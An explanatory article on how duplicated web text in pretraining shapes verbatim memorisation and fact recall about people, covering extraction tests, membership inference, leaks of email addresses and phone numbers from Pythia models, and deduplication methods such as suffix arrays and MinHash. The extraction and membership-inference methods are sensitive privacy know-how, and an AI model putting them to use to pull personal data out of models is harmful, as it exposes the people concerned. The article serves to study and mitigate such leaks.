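# How duplicated text in pretraining shapes what language models remember about real people

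## What it means for a language model to remember a person

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to pieces of text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT run on one. The pieces, called tokens, are whole words or parts of words. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge corpus, most of which usually comes from the public web. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an openly documented model family, describes a pretraining corpus of about 6 trillion tokens. Much of what people post online is about other people, so a pretrained model can often answer questions about named individuals although nobody entered any facts about them.

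Hundreds of websites may carry the same stock biography of one person, while most people appear on one page or none. For example, an invented engineer, Ottilie Brandreth, has a short biography written by her speaking agency. It opens "Ottilie Brandreth is chief engineer of the Solway Harbour Trust", and 400 websites carry it word for word. Her birthplace, Kendal, appears only in a local newspaper article about a school prize-giving, which doesn't mention her job. A model trained on all these pages processes her job title 400 times in identical words and her birthplace once.

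### How pretraining works, and why there is nothing to look up

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* illustrates training with an unfinished sentence, "Instead of turning left, she turned". Several endings are plausible ("right", "around", "back"), and at first the model's choices are close to random. At each position in the text, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The training procedure then computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 4.6 for a probability of 1 per cent and about 0.7 for 50 per cent. The procedure then shifts each of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, slightly in the direction that would have lowered the penalty.

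*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes the goal of pretraining as minimizing the average of −log p̂(x), where x is a text from the corpus and p̂(x) is the probability the model assigns to it. Each copy of a text counts separately in this average. Brandreth's biography contributes 400 terms and the newspaper article contributes one, so predicting the biography well lowers the average far more than predicting the article well.

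When pretraining ends, the weights are what remains. They contain no list of the 401 pages and no record of which page moved which weight. Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LUMOS*, put the contrast with a database this way: a model reconstructs knowledge through computation at the moment of answering and does not retrieve it. A question about Brandreth goes in as numbers, the weights transform those numbers, and a probability for each possible next token comes out. (Many chatbots can also search the web while answering, and then they do have pages to draw on. What follows concerns the weights alone.)

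Tracing a model's answer back to its training documents requires a system separate from the model. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built *OLMoTrace*, which finds word-for-word matches between the output of the open OLMo models and their training text. It searches a sorted index of 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens, stored on 40 terabytes of disks. They caution that a match does not show that the document caused the output. Outsiders cannot build even this for most commercial models, because the companies keep their training text private.

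Some training text survives in the weights, although OpenAI states that its models "do not store or retain copies" of their training data. Cooper and Grimmelmann, in *The Files are in the Computer* (2024), a study of copyright and memorisation, argue that any training text a model can write out must be stored somewhere in its parameters. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) treats the point as uncontroversial among machine-learning researchers. OpenAI acknowledges, in an explainer on its technology, that its models may occasionally repeat widely quoted content. The disagreement is partly about the word "copy". No file inside the model holds Brandreth's biography, but training may have set the weights so that its opening words make the rest of it the most likely continuation. In that case, the model can reveal much the same information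 about her as if it held a copy.

### Repeating, recalling and guessing

A model that produces a sentence about Brandreth may be repeating text, recalling a fact or guessing. It may be repeating text, as when someone supplies the opening words of the agency biography and the model continues it word for word. This ability is called verbatim memorisation. It may be recalling a fact, as when someone asks "What does Ottilie Brandreth do for a living?", a question that appears nowhere in the corpus, and the model answers that she is a chief engineer. This is called fact recall, and its strictest test is a name-only prompt, which supplies the person's name and no other detail. Or the model may be guessing, producing an answer that fits the pattern of such answers without having retained anything about her.

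In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) distinguish the first two in nearly these terms. They define verbatim memorisation as an exact match with a stretch of training tokens, and factual memorisation as the ability to answer questions about facts that the model met only inside documents. For example, a model might be asked why cats see well in the dark when its training corpus explained this only in an encyclopedia-style article on cats' eyes. They point out that models very often learn a fact without memorising any passage that contains it. It is just as conceivable that a model could complete Brandreth's biography from its first line but fail to answer a question about it worded differently.

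Guessing is harder to spot, because a guess can be as fluent as a memory. Suppose the newspaper article left no usable trace in the model. When asked for Brandreth's birthplace, the model still has to give every possible next token a probability, and for a British harbour engineer "Liverpool" might come out on top. If the model states this confidently and it is false, the answer is a confabulation, a specific false claim that is not based on any memory. Papers usually call it a hallucination. Answering "I don't know" instead is called abstention. A guess can also be right by luck. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a birthday that a model has no information about, where a guessed date is right one time in 365.

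A correct answer therefore does not prove recall. Ye and colleagues sort answers into four cases, by whether the fact was in the training data and whether the answer was right. If the corpus included the newspaper article, the correct answer "Kendal" looks like memory, and "Liverpool" is a failure to express something that was in the corpus. If the corpus lacked the article, "Kendal" must come from somewhere else, and "Liverpool" is an error one would expect. Lucky guesses can still look like memories, so Ye and colleagues also ask each question many times and measure how often the most common answer comes up. This helps, but a model that always answered "Liverpool" would get a perfect score for consistency.

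A model can repeat text for different reasons. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng and colleagues, 2024) separates reciting much-copied text from reconstructing text that follows a template, such as a column of rising numbers. A model can reproduce a templated sequence perfectly even if the sequence never appeared in its corpus. The third category, recollection, covers passages that the model reproduces word for word even though they are neither much copied nor templated. Despite its name, recollection in this sense is a kind of repeating and is distinct from fact recall.

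### Extractable text

The standard test for repetition comes from *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022). A string s is extractable from a model f with k tokens of context if the training data contains a string p, exactly k tokens long, immediately followed by s, and f outputs s when prompted with p under greedy decoding. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely next token, so the test gives the same result each time. Chatbots usually pick tokens with some randomness, which is one reason the same question can get different answers.

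Their example is a corpus that contains the sequence "My phone number is 555-6789". The prompt p is "My phone number is" and the target s is "555-6789". Given the prompt, the model scores every possible next token. If "555" scores highest, it is added to the prompt, and the process repeats until the end of the number. If the top choice matches at every step, the number is extractable with k = 4 (the example counts words, although the definition counts tokens). If another token scores even slightly higher than the right one at any step, the string does not count as extractable with this prompt.

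The definition requires the prompt to be real training text, so the test is more useful to a researcher who has the corpus than to a stranger who has only a name. A string may be extractable with a long context but not with a short one, so the value of k should always be reported with the result. The definition also doesn't require the string to be linked to a person, and the phone number in the example isn't linked to anyone. Even if a model passed this test on every sentence of Brandreth's biography, we would not know whether it could answer a question about her. Some researchers also call facts "extractable", meaning only that some suitable prompt makes the model produce the fact.

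Other definitions ask different questions. Neel and Chang (2023), in *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models*, set the main ones side by side:

- Their basic version of extractability accepts any prompt at all, whether or not it comes from the corpus. This is closer to what a user does, but it also admits prompts that give away most of the answer.
- k-eidetic memorisation adds that the string may appear in at most k training examples. Here k counts documents and not tokens. If the newspaper's sentence about Kendal came out of a model, it would meet this standard with k = 1, whereas the biography would need k = 400.
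- Exposure measures how far the true string outranks similar alternatives. For a nine-digit number there are a billion candidates, so if the model rates the true one as the likeliest of all, its exposure is log₂ of a billion, about 30. A true number in the middle of the ranking scores about 1.
- Counterfactual memorisation compares models trained with a passage against models trained without it.

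The last definition comes closest to measuring how a particular page changed a model. Carlini and colleagues did not use it because it can require training hundreds or thousands of models, which is impractical at this scale. The survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) still divides definitions into those that match strings, exactly or approximately, and those that compare a model's losses (the training penalty described above).

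### Counting copies and counting mentions

An exact duplicate is a passage that appears word for word more than once in the corpus. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) count only passages of at least 50 tokens, which excludes common phrases. A near-duplicate matches another passage except for small changes. Lee and colleagues found two copies of a news story that were identical except that one began "MINEOLA, N.Y. - New York officials say" and the other "(AP) - New York officials say". To calculate the edit similarity of two texts, they divide the number of edits needed to turn one into the other by the length of the longer text, then subtract the result from one. They call two documents duplicates if a quick first screening pairs them and their edit similarity is above 0.8.

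Under this threshold, two near-duplicates can make conflicting claims about a person. Suppose one site updates Brandreth's 200-token biography to read "former chief engineer". The inserted token leaves the edit similarity at about 0.995, so the two versions are near-duplicates even though they disagree about whether Brandreth still holds the job.

The other two counts concern people rather than passages. Entity frequency is the number of documents that mention a given person, which for Brandreth is 401. The co-occurrence count is the number of documents that mention both the person and the answer to a question about that person. For the question of which city Dante was born in, for example, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) count the documents that contain both Dante and Florence in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. Brandreth co-occurs with her employer in 400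 documents but with Kendal, her birthplace, in only one. Her birthplace is therefore a singleton fact, one that the corpus contains exactly once. Although Brandreth is not obscure by entity frequency, this fact about her belongs to the long tail, the people and facts that the corpus rarely mentions.

Co-occurrence is only a proxy for a connection between two names, because a document can contain both without connecting them, and the software that decides which person a name refers to sometimes picks the wrong one. Kandpal and colleagues give the example of a question about the designer of the Chrysler Building that also describes it as the tallest brick building of 1930. A page may name the architect and the building but not mention the record.

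Neither of these counts distinguishes copies from independent mentions. For example, they would not tell apart fifty websites reprinting the article that places Brandreth's birth in Kendal and fifty writers each naming the town in an article of their own, in their own words.

| | Fifty copies of one article | Fifty articles by different writers |
|---|---|---|
| Times the same passage appears | 50 | 1 |
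| Entity frequency | 50 | 50 |
| Co-occurrence count for Brandreth and Kendal | 50 | 50 |
| Documents left if all duplicates go | 1 | 50 |
| Writers behind the claim | 1 | up to 50 |

Lee and colleagues observe that people rarely express the same idea in identical words unless one text derives from the other or both quote a common source. Fifty identical articles therefore count as evidence only once. They also train a model differently from fifty separately written articles. In the copies, "Kendal" always follows the same words, so a model can predict it by completing that one passage. In the separate articles, the town appears in different wording ("the Kendal-born engineer", "she left Kendal at eighteen"), but all of them mention Brandreth, so a model that links the name to the town lowers its penalty in every one. This is a reason to expect that varied mentions favour recall and copies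 favour repetition, but the argument rests only on the training procedure and needs to be tested by experiment. Varied wording also does not guarantee independent evidence, since fifty journalists can all have relied on the same press release.

### Remembered claims can be false

Pretraining does not check whether a statement is true. OpenAI explains that the statements in a pretraining corpus carry no true or false labels, so the model sees only examples of fluent text. Kalai and colleagues list "Garbage in, Garbage out" among the sources of error, because large corpora contain many factual mistakes and a pretrained model may reproduce them. They also argue mathematically that errors would arise even from a corpus without mistakes. If Brandreth left the Harbour Trust two years ago and her agency never revised the biography, then 400 pages train the model towards a job she no longer holds.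 A model that names the Trust would be recalling its training text accurately but giving the user a false answer. Unlike an invented birthplace, the outdated job has a source that someone could find and correct.

The two claims therefore require evidence on different questions. For the job title, the question is whether 400 copies of one text enable a model to answer a question about Brandreth from her name alone, or only to continue the text. For the birthplace, it is whether a single mention is enough for recall and, if not, whether the model abstains or names a town anyway.

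## Comparing what models repeat with what public corpora contain

A few language models have public pretraining corpora, so researchers can count how many copies of each passage a corpus contains and check which passages the model reproduces. They count copies with a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus sorted by the text that starts there, which puts identical passages next to each other. To test the model, they either let it write freely from an empty prompt or give it the opening of a real passage and see whether it completes the rest.

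Researchers who compare model output with public corpora don't control how often each passage was copied, and an agency biography differs from a report of a school prize-giving in more ways than the number of copies. The design can show that models repeat copied text more often, but it is harder to establish that the copying is the reason.

### Free writing and the cube of the count

Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, let models with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters generate text freely. The models were trained on two collections of web text, OpenWebText and C4. The researchers counted exact copies of every 100-character sequence in the training data, then estimated how often each sequence would appear if the model generated as much text as its corpus contains. For comparison, a model that had stored its corpus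 perfectly and sampled from it at random would, on average, produce each sequence as many times as it appears in the corpus.

The real models fell far short of that, especially on rare text. On average, they generated a sequence with 10 copies in the training data about 1,000 times as often as a sequence with one. If the rate follows a power law, R(d) = c·dᵃ, where d is the number of copies and c is the rate for a single copy, then R(10)/R(1) = 10ᵃ = 1,000, so a = 3. The rate would then grow roughly as the cube of the number of copies, so two copies would give 8 times the output of one copy, and five copies would give 125 times.

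The same figures imply an upper limit on how often unique text appears. A sequence with 10 copies comes out fewer than 10 times in a corpus-sized sample, so a sequence with one copy comes out less than once in a hundred such samples. The cubic relationship is only a rough summary, though, and can't hold indefinitely. It would predict that the 400 copies of Brandreth's biography produce 64 million times the output of a single copy, which is more than the yardstick allows unless single copies almost never appear.

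Kandpal and colleagues found the same steep curve with shorter and longer sequences, different sampling methods, and models of different sizes. One of their checks suggests that exposure may not fully explain the curve. Training for twice as many passes over the corpus roughly tripled the output at every copy count. If exposure alone explained the cubic relationship, doubling exposure should have multiplied the output by eight. A second pass isn't quite the same as a second copy, but the smaller increase leaves open the possibility that much-copied passages are also easier to learn.

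### Supplying the true opening

Carlini and colleagues studied the GPT-Neo models, which have 125 million to 6 billion parameters, and the Pile, the models' 825-gigabyte training corpus. They took passages of 50 to 500 tokens from the Pile, gave the model everything except the last 50 tokens, and counted a passage as extractable only if the model wrote exactly those 50. Because a random sample would contain almost no heavily copied text, they drew 1,000 passages from each band of copy counts, such as 6 to 8 copies or 724 to 861 copies.

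The share of extractable passages rose log-linearly with the number of copies, so each doubling from 2 copies to about 900 added about the same number of percentage points. The share also rose log-linearly with model size, by 19 percentage points for a tenfold larger model.

Longer prompts also made more passages extractable. With 50 tokens of context (about 25 words), 33 per cent of the passages were extractable from the 6-billion-parameter model, and with 450 tokens, 65 per cent were. Someone who already has most of a page about a person can therefore extract more from the model than someone who has only one line.

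These percentages come from a sample deliberately chosen to include a lot of duplicated text. In a uniform sample of the Pile, the same model completed the last 50 tokens of a 1,000-token passage only 7 per cent of the time. Carlini and colleagues estimate that at least 1 per cent of the whole corpus is extractable.

The two curves have different shapes, one a straight line against the logarithm of the copy count and the other a cube, because they measure different things. The first shows the share of passages that a model completes, which cannot exceed 100 per cent, while the second shows rates of free writing, which can differ by factors of thousands. Completion tests also give the model a long, genuine opening that leads it to the right passage, which in free writing it has to reach without help. Both studies found that models seldom reproduce text with few copies.

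To estimate how many of these passages a model could finish without having seen them, Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2, a model family trained on a different corpus. GPT-2 completed about 6 per cent of the passages, compared with 40 per cent for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. The passages GPT-2 completed were mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases. Roughly one in seven of the GPT-Neo completions may therefore not depend on memory of the passage, but the rest are hard to explain without it.

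### Detecting that a passage was in the corpus

A model might carry traces of a passage that it never writes out. Researchers use membership inference to look for these traces, usually by checking whether the model predicts the passage unusually well. They commonly score such tests by AUC, the probability that the test ranks a random training passage above a random passage from outside the training data. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1.

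Kandpal and colleagues tried three tests for whether text generated by one of their models came from its training data. Each test compared how well the model predicted a passage with some measure of how easy the passage is to predict in general, such as how far a compression program can shrink it. The AUC reached 0.90 for passages with many copies in the training data, but for passages with a single copy all three tests were on average close to chance. When the researchers set the best test to wrongly flag only 1 in 1,000 passages from outside the training data, it still caught 10 per cent of the single-copy passages, against 60 per cent of the most copied ones.

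A more recent test used exact counts. Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, took sentences from the middle of six well-known novels and looked up how often each appeared in the corpora of two model families, OLMo 2 and Pythia. On a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, a simple loss test scored 0.66 for sentences with 1 to 9 copies, 0.59 for 10 to 99 and 0.57 for 100 to 999, which is flat within the margin of error. It scored 0.83 on twelve famous lines with a median of about 1,200 copies. (The earlier tests may have picked up copying sooner because they looked only at passages the model had already produced.)

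Famous lines have many copies in every corpus, so this jump could come from whatever makes them famous. Nik Khah therefore ran the same sentence through one model from each family to test whether the model with more copies in its corpus predicted it better. It did, but only slightly, with a rank correlation of about −0.08, where −1 would be a perfect relation. Duplication accounted for under 1 per cent of the variation.

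Nik Khah also showed that a test for memorization can easily seem to succeed. Researchers often make a non-training sentence by changing one word of a training sentence. The models preferred the original more than 90 per cent of the time, by about the same margin whether it had one copy or a hundred. Below about a thousand copies, they preferred it because its author had chosen a more fitting word, not because they had memorized it.

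Tests that use more compute do better by comparing the model with reference models, whose training data the researcher controls. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) reports that such tests can succeed on pretrained models, but that their success doesn't correlate with extraction. A researcher could conceivably show that the newspaper article about Brandreth was in a corpus even if no prompt makes the model repeat it.

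### Email addresses and phone numbers

Contact details are a useful test because they identify someone and are either right or wrong. For *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) built software that flags email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses (the numerical addresses of computers on the internet). They ran it on the Pile and checked a sample by hand, which left 483 genuine instances. Then they gave six Pythia models, which were trained on the Pile, up to 80 tokens of the text before each instance and recorded whether each model reproduced the instance exactly.

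| Reproduced exactly | Pythia-160M | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 2.3% | 19.6% |
| IP addresses | 4.7% | 14.2% |
| US and Canadian phone numbers | 1.6% | 3.3% |
| The same with the +1 country code | 1.2% | 4.9% |
| All 483 instances | 2.7% | 13.6% |

Each phone-number row is based on a few successes. Shorter prompts weakened the effect without removing it. With 10 tokens of context, the largest model's answers still had an average similarity of 0.34 to the true string, where 1 is an exact match.

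Subramani and colleagues broke their results down by type, model size and prompt length, but not by number of copies. Some of the addresses may belong to help desks or mailing lists that appear on thousands of pages, and a model might write such an address after almost any prompt. *Leak It* (Maricato, 2026) added a control for this. It tested 500 Pile documents, each containing an email address or phone number, with 32 attempts per document. A document counted only if the model produced its exact string after the right text and not after text from elsewhere. By that standard, Pythia-6.9B reproduced the string for 16.6 per cent of the documents. For email addresses alone, the control reduced the rate from 26.7 to 21.3 per cent.

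Maricato's conclusion that each of these leaks is attributable to one particular document seems too strong. The control excludes strings that the model writes regardless of context, but an address that appears in fifty similar documents would pass it, as would one that the model could work out. If the preceding text names Ottilie Brandreth and the Solway Harbour Trust, a model that knows how organisations usually form addresses might assemble hers from these. The lower rates for phone numbers, which can't be derived from a name, fit this explanation, but they also fit others. Running the same test on documents written after the corpus was collected would help to settle whether the model derives addresses this way.

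### Larger models

The 2022 curves are dated because they come from models of at most 6 billion parameters, and openly documented models have since reached 32 billion and more. Chen, Han and Miyao (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, compared 20 models of up to 32 billion parameters from six families. They prompted each model with 32 tokens and checked whether it reproduced the next 32. The share of memorised sequences still rose log-linearly with model size within a family, but it differed by up to a factor of 100 between families. StarCoder, trained only on code, memorised nearly 10 per cent of the sampled sequences. Olmo 3 memorised a smaller share than OLMo 2 at the same size, which Chen and colleagues attribute to its larger corpus. The same number of copies can therefore lead to very different amounts of repetition from model to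 model.

Newer work also finds that models reproduce a passage more as its number of copies in the training data grows, though not under every training method. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) reports the same log-linear rise in training runs with controlled repetition. *Apertus* (2025) describes two models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, trained on a corpus into which passages from old books had been inserted up to 128 times. The training loss skipped some tokens, so the models never trained on a whole passage without gaps. Neither model reproduced the inserted passages any better than unrelated books.

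*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison to the GPT-2 one with a newer model, OLMo 2 32B. It tests the model on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before its training cutoff and 5,000 from after it. Given a 50-token prompt, the model correctly produced the next 10 tokens for 7.54 per cent of the older passages and 1.84 per cent of the newer ones, which serve as a false-positive baseline. About a quarter of the apparent memorisation was thus just good prediction. When the target was 50 tokens, the figures were 0.74 and 0.04 per cent. Short matches are therefore weak evidence of memorisation, which matters for claims about people because a name, job title or town is usually only a few tokens long.

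*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) suggests that a much larger share of text is guessable. It identified passages that a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model could complete, trained a new version with those passages replaced by other text, and found that the new model still completed more than 60 per cent of them. Cooper and colleagues object to conclusions of this kind because near-duplicates may remain in the corpus after the exact passage is removed. If they are right, many of those completions are memories of almost identical text. The model also had to produce only 25 tokens per passage, which would make guessing easier.

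Cooper and colleagues also found the opposite problem, that a model can memorise text that it hardly ever outputs. They compared Dan Brown's *The Da Vinci Code* with a newer book of his that Llama 3.1 70B could not have trained on. By this measure, the model had memorised 68.5 per cent of the older book, but only 12.3 per cent would come out word for word within 100,000 attempts.

### Simple text and unusual prompts

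Duplicated text is often simple. Carlini and colleagues found that T5, a model that fills in blanks, was more likely to memorise passages with 138 to 158 copies than passages with 159 to 196, although memorisation usually rises with duplication. The passages in the lower band consisted mainly of whitespace. In Pythia, Chen and colleagues found that about three quarters of the memorised sequences were code, mathematics or similarly rigid text, and under a tenth were ordinary prose, though the share of prose grew with model size. Emails also contain boilerplate, such as signatures and disclaimers. In *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026) concluded that duplicated and templated text largely drives memorisation of emails and chats, but they studied fine-tuning, a shorter stage of training that follows pretraining.

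The prompts are unusual too, since hardly anyone who wants to know about Brandreth begins by typing the first 50 tokens of her agency's page. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, measured the effect of the prompt on Olmo 3 32B and two 7-billion-parameter models. They searched each model's full corpus for stretches of at least 50 tokens that matched its output. Such stretches appeared in 9.0 to 13.6 per cent of outputs when the prompt was the opening of a real training document, but in only 0.4 to 0.9 per cent when it was an everyday sentence written by a volunteer.

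With no prompt at all, the rate for Olmo 3 was 41.4 per cent. Of the 100 matching outputs that Barmina and colleagues inspected in this setting, 72 were coding exercises or code. Such boilerplate is expected, but exact duplication did not account for every match. For one of the smaller models, 6.6 per cent of unprompted outputs contained a long stretch that occurs exactly once in the corpus. This seems to contradict the 2022 finding that models almost never reproduce single-copy text. Part of the explanation may be that exact counts are minimums, because, as Nik Khah points out, a curly quotation mark or a moved line break is enough to make the search miss a copy. A stretch with a count of one may therefore have many near-duplicates.

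All three models were base models, which have not been trained as chatbots, and that further training could raise or lower the rates. Barmina and colleagues also did not test prompts that mention a document's topic, title or author without quoting it, which are the closest to a question about a person.

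## What removing duplicate text prevents and what it leaves

Researchers can test whether duplication itself makes models repeat text by removing the duplicates and training a second model on what remains. Lee and colleagues wrote two programs that remove duplicates, then trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on three versions of C4: the original, one without repeated passages, and one without near-duplicate documents. Two later studies, by Kandpal and colleagues and by Carlini and colleagues, tested the same models.

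### Deleting repeated passages

The program for exact duplicates joins all the documents into one long sequence and builds a suffix array, which lists the sequence's endings in sorted order. Lee and colleagues use the example of "banana", whose endings in alphabetical order are "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na" and "nana". The neighbours "ana" and "anana" both begin with "ana", so "ana" occurs twice in the word. The program reads down the corpus's sorted list once, compares each entry with the next, and records every pair that begins with the same 50 tokens or more. It then deletes only the shared passage from one of the two documents.

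Matches of under 10 tokens are common in any text. Lee and colleagues inspected 25-token matches by hand, found none that were accidental, and set the minimum match length at 50 tokens to be safe.

Suppose a conference programme prints Brandreth's agency biography between those of other speakers. The deduplication software would remove her biography and keep the rest of the programme. But it would leave the words "born in Kendal" in place, however many pages contained them, unless the surrounding text matched too.

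### Matching whole documents

Near-duplicates need a different method, because one changed word can break a 50-token match. Comparing every pair of documents is out of the question, since C4's 365 million documents form more than 60 quadrillion pairs. Lee and colleagues therefore used MinHash, a way of finding likely matches without comparing every pair:

1. The program splits each document into overlapping runs of five words. "Ottilie Brandreth is chief engineer of the Solway Harbour Trust" contains six such runs, starting with "Ottilie Brandreth is chief engineer" and "Brandreth is chief engineer of".
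2. The similarity of two documents, s, is the number of runs they share divided by the number of different runs in the two together.
3. A hash function turns each run into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same run. The program keeps only the smallest number in each document. Every run has the same chance of receiving the smallest number, so the probability that two documents have the same smallest number is s.
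4. The program repeats this with 9,000 hash functions and sorts the resulting numbers into r = 450 groups of b = 20. Two documents become a candidate pair if all 20 numbers agree in at least one group.

The probability that one group agrees is s^b, so the probability that all r groups disagree is (1 − s^b)^r. Two documents therefore become a candidate pair with probability

P = 1 − (1 − s^b)^r.

For s = 0.8, s^20 is about 0.0115 and P is about 0.995. For s = 0.6, s^20 is about 0.00004 and P is about 0.016. The program then calculates the true value of s for each candidate pair and counts the pair as duplicates only if both s and the edit similarity are above 0.8.

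A few edits lower s quickly, because each changed word breaks all five runs that contain it. Suppose an agency sends out a 300-word story about Brandreth's appointment, which has 296 runs. One newspaper prints it unchanged, and another changes 15 scattered words, which breaks 75 runs. The two versions then share 221 of their 371 distinct runs, so s is about 0.6. The table shows s for other numbers of changes.

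| Scattered one-word changes | Approximate s | Probability of becoming a candidate pair |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.9 | almost 1 |
| 6 | 0.8 | 0.995 |
| 10 | 0.7 | 0.30 |
| 15 | 0.6 | 0.016 |

The program would almost certainly remove one of the two stories if they differed in six words, and would keep both if they differed in fifteen, even though 95 per cent of the words would be the same and the edit similarity would be about 0.95. The exact method wouldn't help either if the fifteen changes were evenly spread, because the unchanged stretches between them would be only about 19 words long. If the second newspaper rewrote the story from scratch, the two versions might not share any five-word run, although both would say that Brandreth was born in Kendal.

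### How much duplication the corpora contained

Lee and colleagues found near-duplicates among 3.04 per cent of the documents in C4 and 13.63 per cent of those in RealNews, a corpus of news articles. Exact repeats of 50 tokens or more made up 7.18 per cent of C4's tokens and 19.4 per cent of RealNews's. In English Wikipedia, which volunteers edit by hand, only 0.39 per cent of the documents were near-duplicates.

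The makers of C4 and RealNews had already tried to remove duplicates. For RealNews, they discarded any article whose first 100 characters matched those of another. This method misses duplicates when a site adds text at the top. A Reuters story about motorcyclists in Southeast Asia, for example, was in the corpus both with and without a photo caption before its opening line. Many near-duplicates in the news corpora were articles that several sites had published with slightly different formatting.

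Most clusters of near-duplicates in C4 were pairs, but one had 250,933 members. Much of the near-duplicate text was computer-generated, with only the names of places, products or businesses changed. C4 also contained five identical copies of a self-help author's stock biography, which mentions 30 books and thousands of television and radio appearances.

### Models trained with and without duplicates

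Lee and colleagues had each of the three models write 100,000 texts from an empty prompt, then repeated the test with the first 32 tokens of real documents as prompts. They measured the percentage of generated tokens that fell inside a passage of at least 50 tokens copied from the training data. These are the results after one pass over the corpus:

| Prompt | Original C4 | Near-duplicates removed | Repeated passages removed |
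|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.93% | 0.19% | 0.14% |
| Training document with duplicates | 35.88% | 3.34% | 5.71% |
| Training document without duplicates | 0.42% | 0.42% | 0.22% |

Removing duplicates reduced copying by a factor of ten or more when models generated text without a prompt, and by a factor of six to eleven when prompts came from duplicated documents. Removing near-duplicates made no difference when prompts came from unique documents. Even the models trained on cleaned corpora copied more after prompts from duplicated documents than after prompts from unique ones, so the deduplication programs had evidently missed some duplicates.

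Kandpal and colleagues generated a million texts each from the model trained on the original C4 and the one trained without repeated passages, then counted how many different 400-character sequences from the training data appeared in the output. The first model produced 1,427,212 and the second 68,090, about a twentieth as many. When the second model did repeat training text, a test that compared it with a reference model could detect this about as well as it could for the first (AUC 0.87 against 0.88), although two simpler tests did worse. Kandpal and colleagues suggest that the few sequences that survive deduplication may be unusual ones, which are easier to recognise.

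Carlini and colleagues found a smaller benefit when they prompted the models with genuine openings. For passages that occurred fewer than 35 times in the original C4, the model trained on that corpus completed 3.6 per cent and the one trained without repeated passages completed 1.2 per cent. Deduplication helped with passages that occurred up to about 100 times, but not with more heavily copied ones. Carlini and colleagues suspect that any deduplication method efficient enough for hundreds of gigabytes of text will miss some duplicates. If a passage has 1,000 copies and the method misses 5 per cent of them, 50 remain in the corpus. Brandreth's biography, with 400 copies, is in the range where deduplication did not help.

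All three studies tested the same few models, each trained once, so their results are less independent than they look. Carlini and colleagues also tested the OPT models, whose developers had deduplicated their training corpus, which overlaps with the Pile. The 66-billion-parameter OPT model memorised a smaller share of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo model, which has 125 million parameters. But the OPT corpus also differed from the Pile in other ways, so deduplication may not be the reason.

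### What near-duplicates contribute

Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, measured how much a model learns about a passage from altered copies of it. They had a language model write 200 passages of 100 tokens each and decided by coin flip which ones to include in the training data. They placed ten versions of each included passage, the original and nine altered copies, at random points in a public-domain book. They then continued pretraining existing models on 100 such books, totaling 8.8 million tokens, and ran a membership inference test on the original passages. They repeated the procedure with one to ten exact copies so that they could express the effect of one altered copy as a fraction of the effect of an exact one.

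A copy with 10 of its 100 tokens replaced had 60% to 65% of the effect of an exact copy in the reported models, so two such copies had more effect than one exact copy. With half the tokens replaced, a copy had 13% to 19% of the effect. Results were similar across the four models, each from a different developer. On this evidence, the version of Brandreth's story with 15 changed words in 300 would probably keep well over half the effect of an exact copy, even though neither of Lee and colleagues' programs would remove it.

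Shared wording mattered much more than shared meaning. Replacing a tenth of the tokens with random words instead of plausible ones only reduced the fraction from 0.65 to 0.54. Paraphrases by three chatbots kept the meaning but had fractions of only 0.13 to 0.34, and those that shared more wording with the original had larger effects. The fraction also fell, to about 0.53, when Shilov and colleagues shuffled pieces of a passage so that a tenth of its token pairs changed order.

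Shilov and colleagues then looked for near-duplicates in SlimPajama, a 627-billion-token corpus. Its makers had already removed near-duplicate documents, which cut its size by almost half. The team took 100 passages that each still had about 1,000 exact copies, searched 5 per cent of the corpus and scaled up the results. On average, each passage had another 3,000 near-duplicates with up to 10 per cent of tokens edited, and over 20,000 with up to half edited.

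In the real corpus, a copy with 10 per cent edited has 0.6 to 0.8 of the effect of an exact one, so 3,000 of them would have the effect of 1,800 to 2,400 exact copies. That is more than the exact copies contribute, but it assumes that the fractions hold for thousands of copies, and the training experiment tested no more than ten. The 20,000 copies have much less effect than the same number of exact copies would, because many are heavily edited and have only 0.2 to 0.4 of the effect of an exact one. Ntumba (2026), in *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards*, a summary published by Imperial College London, gives both the 60 to 80 per cent and the 20,000 without saying that they refer to different degrees of editing.

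Shilov and colleagues estimated that also removing every repeated passage of 50 tokens would still leave an average of 2,500 near-duplicates per passage with up to 20 per cent of their tokens edited, and 6,000 with up to 30 per cent. These estimates fit Carlini and colleagues' explanation of why deduplication stopped helping with the most copied passages. But Shilov and colleagues deliberately chose heavily repeated passages, and a passage picked at random would have few near-duplicates or none.

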